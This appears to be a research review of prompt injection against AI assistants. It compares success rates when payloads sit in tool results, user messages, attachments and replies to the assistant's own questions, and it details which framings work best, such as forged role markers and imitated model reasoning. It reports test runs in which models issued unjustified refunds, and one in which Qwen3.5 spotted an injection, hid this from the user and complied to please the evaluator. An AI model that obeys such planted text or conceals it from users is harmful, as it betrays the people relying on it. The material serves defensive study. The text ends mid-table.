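Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Many of the other injections appear to be attempts by website owners to keep scrapers away. In the Common Crawl sample, 80.6% of injections came from the site's operator and 1.8% came from users, for example in forum comments. The total number of injections is therefore a poor estimate of how many people are trying to steal data from users of chat assistants.

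The instructions often stayed online for a long time. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. That sample includes only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so the figure doesn't show how long a newly planted instruction will last. In January 2026, the researchers reloaded pages that had instructions in the HTML and found that about 34% of those instructions were gone.

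To test whether models would comply, they took 100 of the prompts and had 13 models summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received HTML and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The small models complied most, in 8.0% of plain-text runs. The low rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect inputs too long for some models, which produced errors instead of answers. The plain-text rate may also understate compliance, since reducing a page to its text would normally remove instructions in headers and comments before the model saw them.

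The count is a lower bound for the pages searched because the phrase search could miss injections in other languages or with unusual wording, and a site might show its instructions only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, so the October 2025 sample may already understate the problem. These figures don't cover mailboxes or shared drives, which Common Crawl can't access.

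For email, there is a documented sample but no comparable count. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on sender reputation. The message included a password-protected attachment and its password, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. Hidden instructions in the email could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

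The prompt injection was in the email itself, and the attachment was meant to deceive the recipient. The injection was pre-positioned if the assistant read the email from the mailbox. The attack relied on the recipient to complete the last step after reading the summary, so the assistant needed no tool for sending data or changing an account. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was.

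## How the message role of poisoned text affects whether the model obeys it

The instruction hierarchy ranks user messages above tool results, so a model should be less likely to obey a payload in a retrieved email, which arrives as a tool result, than the same words in a user's message. This is true of some models, but attackers can often overcome the disadvantage by writing the payload differently.

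### What the instruction hierarchy trains

Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024 as a training goal. Chang, Jun and Lee list the usual order of priority in *ChatInject* (2025) as system, user, assistant, tool. For indirect injection, the boundary between user and tool matters most. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models learn to treat user text as commands and tool text as information for carrying them out.

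Suppose a sentence asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. If the user types the sentence, the assistant should normally forward the invoice. If the sentence appears in a retrieved email, the assistant may mention the request in a summary but should not act on it.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist such an email. It may recognise that the text is a tool result and ignore any command there, whatever its wording. Or it may recognise a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. The hierarchy is meant to produce the first kind of resistance, which would also work against new attacks. The second kind fails when an attacker finds wording that the training did not cover.

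Developers often can't tell whether a model has had this training. Gros and Gleave (2026) note in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* that OpenAI and Meta both state publicly that their models should follow the hierarchy. Many other providers publish nothing about it but accept requests in OpenAI's message format, so a developer might assume that the same hierarchy applies.

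### Why attachments fit the hierarchy badly

When a user attaches a contract and asks for a summary, the user's authority covers the request but not the contract's contents. Under OpenAI's rules, a payload has no authority, whether it is in an attached contract or a retrieved email.

The model has to infer more when the text is in an attached contract than when it is in an email returned by a tool. The tool label marks the whole email as information, but the user label covers both the typed request and the contract, so the model has to treat the contract as an exception within the user message. It can use the file boundary and the document's layout and wording to do this, but an attacker who writes the document controls some of those cues.

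Training the model to ignore every instruction in an attachment wouldn't work either, because a user may attach a form and ask the assistant to complete it according to the notes on page two. Gros and Gleave give a similar example for tool results, in which a user tells a coding assistant to complete the to-do items in a file. They suggest distinguishing "executable" from "non-executable" tool responses. In both cases, the user's request determines which instructions the assistant should follow, so the role label alone can't identify them.

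### Tests that moved the same payload between roles

In an early comparison from May 2025, Helia Estévez of the security company NCC Group placed a payload in the background material for a question. Estévez tested it 100 times in each of three message roles on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. The attack succeeded if the model printed a link containing information from the conversation.

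| Role of the poisoned text | Successful attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| System | 86 |
| Assistant | 92 |
| User | 52 |

The gap between the user role and the other two is far too large to be chance, but the gap between system and assistant could be. The high figure for the assistant role doesn't match the usual ranking, which puts assistant text below user text. This may be because models tend to trust text that looks like their own earlier output. NCC Group advised developers to confine untrusted data to the user role, where attachments usually go, and suggested that AI companies add a separate role for data. It did not test the tool role, so its figures can't be used to compare attachments with retrieved emails.

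A more recent test did compare user and tool text. In August 2026, Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, posted results from a little over 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In the basic version, the user asks about the weather, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool result contains the forecast and a payload telling the model to ignore the question and reply with a code word.

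Claude Opus 5 obeyed this payload in none of six trials when it was in the tool result, and in all six when Fisher delivered the same text as a user turn. If the role made no difference, a split that extreme would occur about once in 460 such experiments, assuming independent trials. But six trials are too few to estimate either rate precisely. With no successes in six, the true rate for the tool result could be as high as 46% at the 95% confidence level.

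The user condition is also unlike an attachment. Someone who types "ignore my question and say this word" is entitled to get the word, so the six replies were correct. To learn about attachments, Fisher would have needed a third condition with the sentence inside a file in the user's message. In the tool condition, Opus 5 may have rejected the payload partly because a command is out of place in a weather report.

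Other models gave very different results. Mistral-large-3, with 675 billion parameters, failed 80 of 90 trials and also obeyed the undisguised payload. Gemma3:4b, with 4 billion, resisted all 90. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, the attacks succeeded less often on larger models, with rates of 94% on the smallest, 83% on the middle one and 34% on the flagship. A tool label can therefore protect one model well and another almost not at all, and model size alone doesn't predict which.

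### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the source of a text more from how it sounds than from the role tags around it. They call the resulting error role confusion. If they are right, a payload in a tool result can gain the authority of a user message by sounding like one.

To measure this, Ye and colleagues built classifiers called role probes. When a model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A role probe uses these to estimate the probability that the token is inside a particular kind of tag. The probes covered five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. The researchers trained each model's probes on 1,250 sequences of ordinary web text, with the same passages wrapped in each kind of tag. Because the words were the same for every role, the probes could learn only how the tags affected the activations.

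Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probes scored the model's reasoning 85% as reasoning, on average. When they removed all the tags, it still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

The next test is closer to an email attack. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and measured how strongly the users' messages registered as user text, first in user tags and then in tool tags. On four open models, the messages inside tool tags still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never scored above 20% as tool text.

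Style is one of several cues. A plain statement that the following text comes from the user also raised the user score. System text had a lower system score the later it came in the context, and inserting real system tags made no difference.

Ye and colleagues did not apply the probes to attached documents. Their account suggests that a model might not treat formal contract prose as user text, even in a user message, but might treat a chatty request hidden in the contract that way. The same would be true if the contract were retrieved instead of attached, so the two channels would differ less than the hierarchy implies.

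### Do the probe scores explain obedience?

A high user score matters for security only if it makes the model more likely to obey. Ye and colleagues tested this with an agent that had access to a secrets file and was summarising a web page. In the page, they hid a command to upload the file. They kept the command the same but framed it in 212 ways, some of which claimed that it came from the user.

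Ye and colleagues then ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the user score of the command. The success rate was 2% in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by score. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the role each framing claimed.

This is strong evidence of a correlation, but a framing that claims to come from the user could separately raise the probe score and make the command more persuasive. A researcher who replicated the work raised this objection and tried to settle it by steering, which means changing the model's activations directly without changing the text. Neither an adjustment based on the probes nor one based on the difference between reasoning text and paraphrases of it changed the attack success rate by a statistically significant amount.

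A later steering experiment, again using gpt-oss-20b and a web page with a hidden command, did find an effect. The researchers recorded the model's activations for the command when the preceding text introduced it as a user message and when it introduced it as a tool message. They used the difference as a direction from "tool" to "user". Pushing the activations in that direction raised the attack success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 80%, while pushing them the other way reduced successful attacks to almost nothing. The researchers ran 50 trials at each strength and compared the results with those for a random direction.

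The second experiment makes it more likely that these activations play a causal role, at least in this model. But the direction may not represent only the speaker's role, because it was derived from two sorts of announcement that may differ in other ways that affect obedience, such as how much they sound like the start of a new task. The experiment also doesn't cover forged reasoning, the subject of one of the replication's failed attempts.

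Ye and colleagues further conclude that current models can't perceive roles reliably and so resist injection by memorising attacks. The Opus 5 result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim. The payload's text was identical in both conditions, so its style alone can't explain why the model always obeyed in one and never in the other. The probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a newer closed model may use its role tags better. A more cautious conclusion is that models use both tags and style, in proportions that vary by model.

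### Forged reasoning and forged role markers

An attacker can also imitate a role that models trust more than the user. Ye and colleagues generated justifications for a harmful request in the style of a model's private reasoning, and inserted them into user messages or tool results. They tested this attack on six OpenAI models (two gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5).

In the agent test, a web page contained a command to upload secrets. Without forged reasoning, the attack succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. With forged reasoning, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts on every model. All these payloads were in tool results, so the tool label did little to stop attacks that imitated the style of the model's reasoning.

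Ye and colleagues also tested forged reasoning in user messages, on a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The user was the attacker here, so this was a jailbreak, not indirect injection, but it shows that the technique can work in the user role, which attachments share. Success rates rose from at most 4% to over 80% on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers paraphrased the forgeries to remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

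These figures describe models from late 2025. In a longer write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that closed frontier models can now mostly resist the attack. They think the models do this by treating reasoning that sounds wrong as suspicious, and they worry that this could also make models less ready to act on their genuine reasoning. The write-up includes no measurements to support that explanation.

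Forged role markers are a more direct kind of imitation. A chat application separates the messages in the context with special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. Chang, Jun and Lee put imitations of these markers inside tool results, so that the payload looked like a new message from a higher-ranking role. They compared these payloads with plain ones on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. The averages below are for six openly available models whose real markers the researchers could look up.

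| Benchmark | Plain payload | Payload with forged markers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5.18% | 32.05% |
| InjecAgent | 15.13% | 45.90% |

On InjecAgent, adding an invented conversation in which the user seemed to approve the action raised the average attack success rate to 52.33%. Results varied widely between models. Forged markers raised success on GLM-4.5 from 0% to 57.3% on InjecAgent but made almost no difference to Grok-2, whose format has only light separators between messages.

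The attacker did not always need to know the model's real markers. On AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o, a closed model, succeeded 6.4% of the time with plain payloads and 40.1% with markers borrowed from OpenAI's open gpt-oss model. Against Gemini-2.5-Pro, however, most borrowed markers worked less well than plain text.

A provider can prevent a marker typed by an outsider from becoming a real one. Ye and colleagues explain that the software may, for example, split it into several ordinary tokens. This protects the structure of the conversation, but the text still looks like a marker. Chang, Jun and Lee found that even randomly altered markers, which a simple filter would miss, worked better than plain payloads on the three models they tested. Resembling a marker was evidently enough to make the attack more effective, as the role confusion account would predict.

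Fisher also tried forged markers on Claude Opus 5, which had obeyed the plain payload in none of six trials. It obeyed in two of six with a generic imitation of a new user turn, and in five of six with markers in the style of Llama 3, a Meta model. Two of six could easily be chance, but five of six is unlikely to be. When Fisher removed the markers and kept the wording, the rate went back to zero. So forged markers inside a tool result may have been enough to get past the boundary between tool and user text, even on the model where that boundary was clearest.

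### Small requests and false refunds

Role labels also seem to offer less protection when the model can follow the payload and still do the user's task. Fisher compared two kinds of payload in tool results. Instructions to include a code word somewhere in the answer succeeded in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%). Instructions to reply with only the code word succeeded in 33 of 96 (34.4%) with calm wording and 37 of 96 (38.5%) with forceful wording.

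Including a harmless word is a weak test of an attack, so 88.5% is not an estimate of how often a damaging attack would work. But a real attacker usually has no reason to stop the user's task. Someone stealing data from a mailbox, for example, would prefer the user to get a normal summary.

In another of Fisher's tests, each model acted as a customer support agent with a tool for issuing refunds, and a support ticket contained a request for an unjustified $500 refund. The models issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials, and 12 of the 16 models did so at least once.

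| Wording of the request | Refunds issued |
|---|---|
| Polite aside | 1 of 48 |
| Calm note that appeared to come from the system | 24 of 48 |
| Explicit instruction to override the refund policy | 9 of 48 |

Fisher thinks the models caught the third version more often than the second because the third was explicit about breaking the rules. The result fits both explanations of resistance, because the second version imitates a trusted source and the third contains phrases that a model could have learned to associate with attacks.

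These tests have weaknesses. Fisher found and corrected four errors in the scoring and design, and the code word made it obvious that the weather task was a test. Qwen3.5 identified the payload as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials, never told the user, and complied 39 times. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to guess what the evaluator wanted. For a model that does this, the attack success rate partly reflects its guess, and it is hard to know whether that makes the rate too high or too low.

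### Would it help to put an attachment in a tool result?

If user messages carry too much authority, a developer could put an attached file's contents in a tool result instead. This doesn't require a real tool, because the application can add a made-up tool call to the conversation and present the file as its result. Gros and Gleave expected moving the file to a tool result to make models harder to manipulate.

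Gros and Gleave tested this on seven models acting as judges, which assess text supplied by someone else. The models had three tasks: deciding whether a mathematics answer was correct, rating a response from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two responses. For every combination of model, task and prompt layout, Gros and Gleave ran 18 automated searches for a payload that produced a favourable verdict. Each search tried its payloads on 20 questions and refined them over seven rounds. They then tested the best payload from each search on 60 new questions.

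The mathematics task gave the clearest results. The table shows the average attack success rate for four of the five layouts. The last two columns show results when the developer also warned the model not to trust the answer it was judging.

| Model | User message | Tool result | User message with warning | Tool result with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
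| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8b | 89% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Without a warning, all seven models did worse when the answer was in a tool result, though for Gemma the difference was within the margin of error. The warning worked very well for GPT-5.4 in the ordinary layout but failed almost completely with the tool result.

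Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between layouts with and without the tool result. Attacks were clearly more successful with the tool result in 29 comparisons and clearly less successful in one, about as many as chance would produce. The other 30 were inconclusive. The effects were smaller and less consistent outside the mathematics task. When the model had to choose between two responses, attacks rarely succeeded in any layout, except on the weakest model.

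The likely explanation is that a tool result can be credible without having authority. Under the hierarchy, models should not follow instructions in a tool result, but it is often the best available source of facts. Search results and the output of a Python script are usually more reliable than a user's memory. Many successful payloads in the mathematics task included a claim that an earlier check had confirmed the answer. Gros and Gleave speculate that models may be more likely to treat such a claim as true when it comes from a tool. Their experiment did not separate false claims from commands.

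When an employer uploads a résumé and asks for an assessment, the model acts as a judge, much as it did in these tests. A payload in the résumé might order the model to recommend the applicant, or it might falsely state that the company has already verified their qualifications. Moving the résumé into a tool result could make the model less likely to follow the order but more likely to be swayed by the false statement.

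Some evidence suggests that models can resist injections in tool results. Gros and Gleave cite an earlier test on GPT-4o-mini that put untrusted data in the output of a dummy tool and found an attack success rate of only 1%. The attack was a simple instruction to ignore previous instructions, with no search for better wording. Reasoning may also help. When Gros and Gleave reran the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate for tool results fell from 97% to 27%. However, they reused payloads optimised against the model's default setting, and a new search might have found stronger ones. They also note that a realistic sequence of file-reading calls could give different results from a single made-up call.

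None of these studies compared an attached PDF with the same PDF in a tool result. A developer considering moving attachments into tool results would have to test the change on the model in use, with payloads that include commands, false claims and forged markers. Testing only plain commands could make the tool result look safer than it is, because those are the attacks the tool label is most likely to stop.

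## What tests on tool-using assistants have found

The test that comes closest to comparing both channels puts the same attacker goal in a tool result and in the user's message. Five of the ten models tested almost never pursued the goal when it was in a tool result, but did so more than half the time when it was in the user's message. However, the test has no attached files, and a model has more reason to distrust text in a file than the user's own request. Most other large tests cover only content that the assistant fetches.

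### One attacker goal in several places

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses 728 scenarios built from AgentDojo's simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user wants to know when their next yoga class is, and the attacker wants the assistant to email everyone the user is meeting that day. In another, the user asks about electric rental cars in Los Angeles, and the attacker wants the assistant to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. A program determines from the record of each run whether the assistant achieved the attacker's goal and whether it completed the user's task.

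The researchers designed eight conditions for each scenario. In four of them, the user makes a complete request. One of these is a control with no attack, and the other three put the attacker's goal in a tool result, at the end of the user's request, or in a second user message. In the other four, the request lacks a necessary detail, such as the type of class, and the assistant has to ask for it with a tool called ask_user. One of these is again a control, and the other three put the attacker's goal in the result of another tool, in the answer that ask_user returns, or in a user message that replies to the question.

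The table shows attack success rates from the paper's appendix for five of the six attack conditions.

| Model | Complete request: tool result | Complete request: end of the request | Complete request: second user message | Missing detail: ask_user answer | Missing detail: user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 75.7% | 64.8% | 2.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 54.0% | 50.4% | 4.9% | 51.6% |
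| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 66.3% | 52.5% | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 33.5% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.1% | 74.7% | 79.4% | 24.3% | 82.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 35.7% | 85.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 68.3% | 66.3% | 63.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 29.8% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 47.0% | 58.4% | 63.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

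For the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the attack success rate was at most 2.2% when the attacker's goal was in a tool result and between 33.5% and 84.5% when it was at the end of the user's request. Sehwag and colleagues describe the user-message rates on frontier models as exceeding 60–80%, but the rates for GPT-5.5 and o3 were lower. The low rate for o3 may partly reflect limited ability. It completed only 44.0% of users' tasks even without an attack, so it would probably often fail at the attacker's tasks too.

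The gap was much smaller for some other models. DeepSeek V3.2 pursued the goal equally often whether it appeared in a tool result or in the user's request. But in the 130 banking scenarios, it pursued the goal more often when it appeared in a tool result (70.8%) than in the request (50.8%), so the direction of the effect can also vary.

The averages also depend on the mix of tasks, since 407 of the 728 scenarios are in the office account. All of Claude Opus 4.7's failures with tool results were in the travel scenarios, where 16.0% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.5 pursued goals at the end of the user's request in 88.7% of Slack scenarios but only 44.7% of office scenarios. A benchmark with more Slack tasks would have shown an even higher average success rate for attacks in the user's message.

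Adding the goal to the request also interfered with the user's task. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 97.8% of users' tasks in the control condition, 93.7% with the goal in a tool result and 38.9% with the goal at the end of the request. Putting the goal in the request cut completion by about half or more on every model. When the goal came in a second user message, Claude's completion rate was the same as in the control condition. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would therefore have a reason to keep the goal out of the user's request, because the user would often see that the task was not done.

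### Answers the assistant asked for

*ASPI* reports that attacks on o3 succeeded 1.8% of the time when placed in ordinary tool results and 34.0% of the time when placed in answers to the assistant's questions, returned by ask_user. Both kinds of text reach the model as tool output, so the tool label alone can't explain the difference.

Sehwag and colleagues split the increase into two parts. Let *A* be the attack success rate over the scenarios in which the model asked a question. The total change is then

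*A*(ask_user answer) − *A*(tool result, complete request) = [*A*(tool result, missing detail) − *A*(tool result, complete request)] + [*A*(ask_user answer) − *A*(tool result, missing detail)]

The first bracket is the effect of having to ask, with the payload still in an ordinary tool result. The second is the effect of moving the payload into the answer. For four of the models, the figures in percentage points are:

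| Model | Total change | Effect of having to ask | Effect of moving the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +31.3 | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +33.3 | +5.0 | +28.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +46.3 | −4.6 | +50.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.2 | −16.1 | +26.3 |

The totals differ slightly from what the previous table would give, because the models asked a question in only 54.0% to 81.0% of scenarios and these comparisons leave out the rest.

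On these four models, having to ask the user a question sometimes made the model more careful, and nearly all of the increase came from moving the payload. A natural explanation is that, after asking a question, the model treats whatever comes back as the user's reply. When other models reviewed the transcripts, they often judged that the assistant had mistaken the attacker's goal for part of the task or had accepted it as necessary. The assistant also often did both the user's task and the attacker's.

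The wording of the payload may have contributed too. Only the attacker's goal stayed the same, although Sehwag and colleagues say they held the attack content fixed. For each answer, a model wrote a new reply that first gave the missing detail and then worked in the attacker's goal. The researchers instructed it to make these replies read like casual messages from a real person. Payloads in ordinary tool results didn't answer a question, so they couldn't fit into the conversation this way. Chang and colleagues found that rewriting payloads can make them more successful, so some of the 32.5 points for o3 could come from the rewriting.

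The paper gives conflicting accounts of Claude Opus 4.7. It calls the model robust in both settings, but elsewhere says that it degrades when it has to ask a question. It also says that on 68 scenarios in which all ten models asked a question, every model was more vulnerable to a payload in the answer than to one in the tool result. The appendix table supports the first account, with attack success rates of 2.1% for tool results and 2.2% for answers. On matched scenarios, Claude was 0.9 percentage points less vulnerable to answers, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125). When the payload was in a user message, the attack success rate was 20.1 percentage points lower if Claude had asked a question than if the request was complete.

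An attacker could get text into such an answer in several ways. The user might look up the missing detail in a poisoned shared document and copy too much of it. This would be inline delivery because the user brings the text in, even though the model receives it as a tool result. If the assistant asks its question in a shared Slack channel, somebody other than the user could reply. Software that assembles the answer from a form or a document search could also add the payload. Sehwag and colleagues did not measure how often these happen. Their test covers one question with one missing detail, and they expect longer exchanges to give attackers more openings. Two simple defences made attacks through these answers succeed less often but did not stop them all.

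### Where an attached file would fall

When Sehwag and colleagues put the attacker's goal at the end of the user's request, the model had no sign that anyone else had written it. As in Fisher's test of Claude Opus 5, acting on the text would usually be right if the user had typed it. The 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore measures how often the model carries out an attacker's goal that appears to come from the user.

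A payload in an attached contract has the same message role as one in the user condition, but the file boundary and layout give the model more reason to suspect it. The rate in the user condition is therefore best read as an upper limit for attached payloads with the same wording. A better-worded payload, such as one with forged role markers, could exceed that rate.

The tool-result rate may not be a lower limit for attachments, because Gros and Gleave found that payloads sometimes worked better in a tool result than in a user message. Even if it were, the rate for an attachment could be anywhere between 0.0% and 54.0% for GPT-5.5, and between 2.2% and 84.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. Ranges this wide are of little use for predicting what would happen to a real upload.

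Watson and colleagues came closer to testing an attachment. They compared injections placed in a document, which is like an attached file, with injections placed at the end of the prompt, which is like the user's own words. Injections in the document succeeded less often (57.0%) than those at the end of the prompt (73.2%), but still more than half the time.

The models had six industrial tasks, such as turning a supplier's safety data sheet into a hazard summary or extracting prices from a vendor's offer. The payloads had five aims:

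- **override** an instruction
- **suppress** information that belongs in the output
- **falsify** a fact
- **break the schema**, the required format of the output
- **exfiltrate** information that should stay out of the output

Payloads at the end of the prompt succeeded more often for every aim. The success rate rose from 37% to 58% for overriding, from 58% to 72% for exfiltration, from 61% to 71% for breaking the schema, and by 22 percentage points for suppression.

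Watson and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to text near the end of the prompt. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the payloads at the end of the prompt were also outside the document. A researcher could separate the two effects by putting the document last in the prompt and the payload in the document's final line. If the attack success rate rose to about 73%, position would be the likely cause. If it stayed at about 57%, the model would seem to treat the document as less authoritative than the text around it.

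Payloads that gave false information succeeded most often. GPT-4o accepted the falsified fact in every trial but followed only 30% of override payloads. The Claude model accepted the false fact in 45% of trials and followed at most 5% of each other kind of payload. Watson and colleagues point out that a falsifying payload contains no request to break a rule. Like an honest correction, it states that a figure is wrong and gives another. Someone who uploads a supplier's offer wants the assistant to believe most of its contents, so a rule against obeying instructions in documents would not catch this kind of payload.

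Noticing a payload wasn't always enough to stop the attack. In one run, the Claude model reported that the offer contained an instruction to change the price to one cent, and it used the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning. The researchers scored the outputs by searching for telltale strings. This method catches such a leak, but it might also count a response as a successful attack when the model quoted a payload only to reject it.

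Several problems limit how far the paper's figures can be trusted. The Claude model appears as Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the list of models but as Claude Sonnet 5 in the results, so its results can't be assigned to a version. Testing every combination of five models, six tasks, five documents per task, five aims, three wordings and two positions would take 4,500 trials, but the paper reports 3,000. Three of the five models were also small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which raised the average. A user of a current commercial assistant should expect a rate below 57%, except perhaps for false information.

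### Files that a tool opens

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* used real files but did not test attachments. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, with the model deepseek-v4-flash. They ran 7,280 attacks in each of two modes. By their rule-based scoring, 5.1% succeeded in "text mode" and 6.2% in "file mode".

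Text mode and file mode both used pre-positioned delivery, because the agent received the poisoned content from a tool it called to read material such as documents, emails, web pages or chat messages. The tool returned a plain-text version of the content in text mode, and text extracted from a real file, such as an email or a spreadsheet, in file mode.

Even the difference between text mode and file mode depends on one type of content, payloads in hidden Unicode characters. These never succeeded in text mode but succeeded in 116 of 455 runs (25.5%) in file mode. Without them, the overall success rate would be slightly higher in text mode (about 5.4%) than in file mode (about 4.9%). When a language model, rather than fixed rules, scored the runs, the rates were almost equal even with these payloads included (5.2% and 5.4%).

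Some of the other types of content also gave different results in the two modes.

| Type of content | Text mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skills (reusable instructions for the agent) | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |

Each figure comes from 455 runs. The changes for hidden Unicode and chat messages are too large to be due to chance, but the change for documents could be. These results still matter for attachments, because an application also has to extract text from an uploaded file. If it passes hidden characters on to the model, a payload written in them can enter through either channel, and a test that pastes plain text into the prompt would miss this.

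The attacker's goal made a bigger difference than the mode. Three of the 35 goals required only that the agent output a certain string, and 35.7% of these attacks succeeded, as scored by the language model. The other 32 required an action, such as sending an email, running a command or transferring money, and 2.5% of those attacks succeeded. The three output goals produced more than half of all successes. If one team tested attachments by asking for a code word and another tested emails by asking for a bank transfer, attachments could look over ten times as dangerous just because the goals differed.

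The payload's wording also affected how often attacks succeeded. Payloads that made the user's task look finished succeeded about 16% of the time, compared with under 6% for unmodified payloads. Payloads that told the agent to ignore its earlier context did worse than unmodified ones, succeeding in only 0.2% of text-mode runs and 1.8% of file-mode runs, perhaps because models have learned to recognise the phrase. These percentages describe one configuration and are not general rates for the framework.

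### What the large public tests leave out

The best-known tests of indirect injection use third-party content and were not designed to compare inline with pre-positioned delivery. BIPIA, a 2023 benchmark, tested language models on such content and led to defences that mark where it begins and ends. AgentDojo, released in 2024, places the payload in the output of the assistant's tools. Sehwag and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks largely model attacks in retrieved content. *ChatInject*, *ContextLure* and other studies use AgentDojo's tasks, so they too mainly provide evidence about pre-positioned delivery.

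The largest recent test of this kind is a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

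The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with ordinary tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, the user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails, and the payload is in a marketing email. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To win, the attacker usually had to get the assistant to take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply.

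The payload was always in outside data such as a tool response, a file or a web page. Dziemian and colleagues describe locations that include fields in tool results, comments and configuration files in code repositories, and adverts on web pages. The agent finds all of this content and opens the files itself, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a PDF that a user attaches.

Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the payload, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. Someone who sends a poisoned email to a stranger rarely knows either. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. The rates can also make a model look safer than it is, because they count every attempt, including early drafts that the participant never submitted for judging. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude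 Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one succeeded in all 37. These counts matter more than the rate per attempt when an attacker can keep trying until something works.

Requiring concealment lowered the rates further. Participants got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final reply. Whether concealment matters as much for attachments depends on the attack. A payload that makes an assistant recommend a job applicant works through the reply itself, so there is no separate action to hide, but the reply still has to look like an honest assessment.

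Successful payloads often worked on more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of them and found that those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Payloads that had worked on weaker models seldom worked on Claude. Text that imitates the model's reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the competition, at 4.3% of attempts, consistent with Ye and colleagues' findings.

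Developers use Gray Swan's tests to check new models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI company's first open model, lists two of them among its outside checks before release. One uses the arena built for indirect prompt injection, and the other is a public bug bounty on the same subject. To interpret a rate from such a test, readers need to know where the payload was. A rate for payloads in tool results is informative about a mail connector but much less so about an upload button. To cover both, a developer would have to report a separate rate for files in the user's message.

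### Why "direct" does not mean inline

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. The paper reports separate success rates for direct and indirect attacks, and the indirect ones succeeded almost five times as often.

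| What the agent did wrong | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
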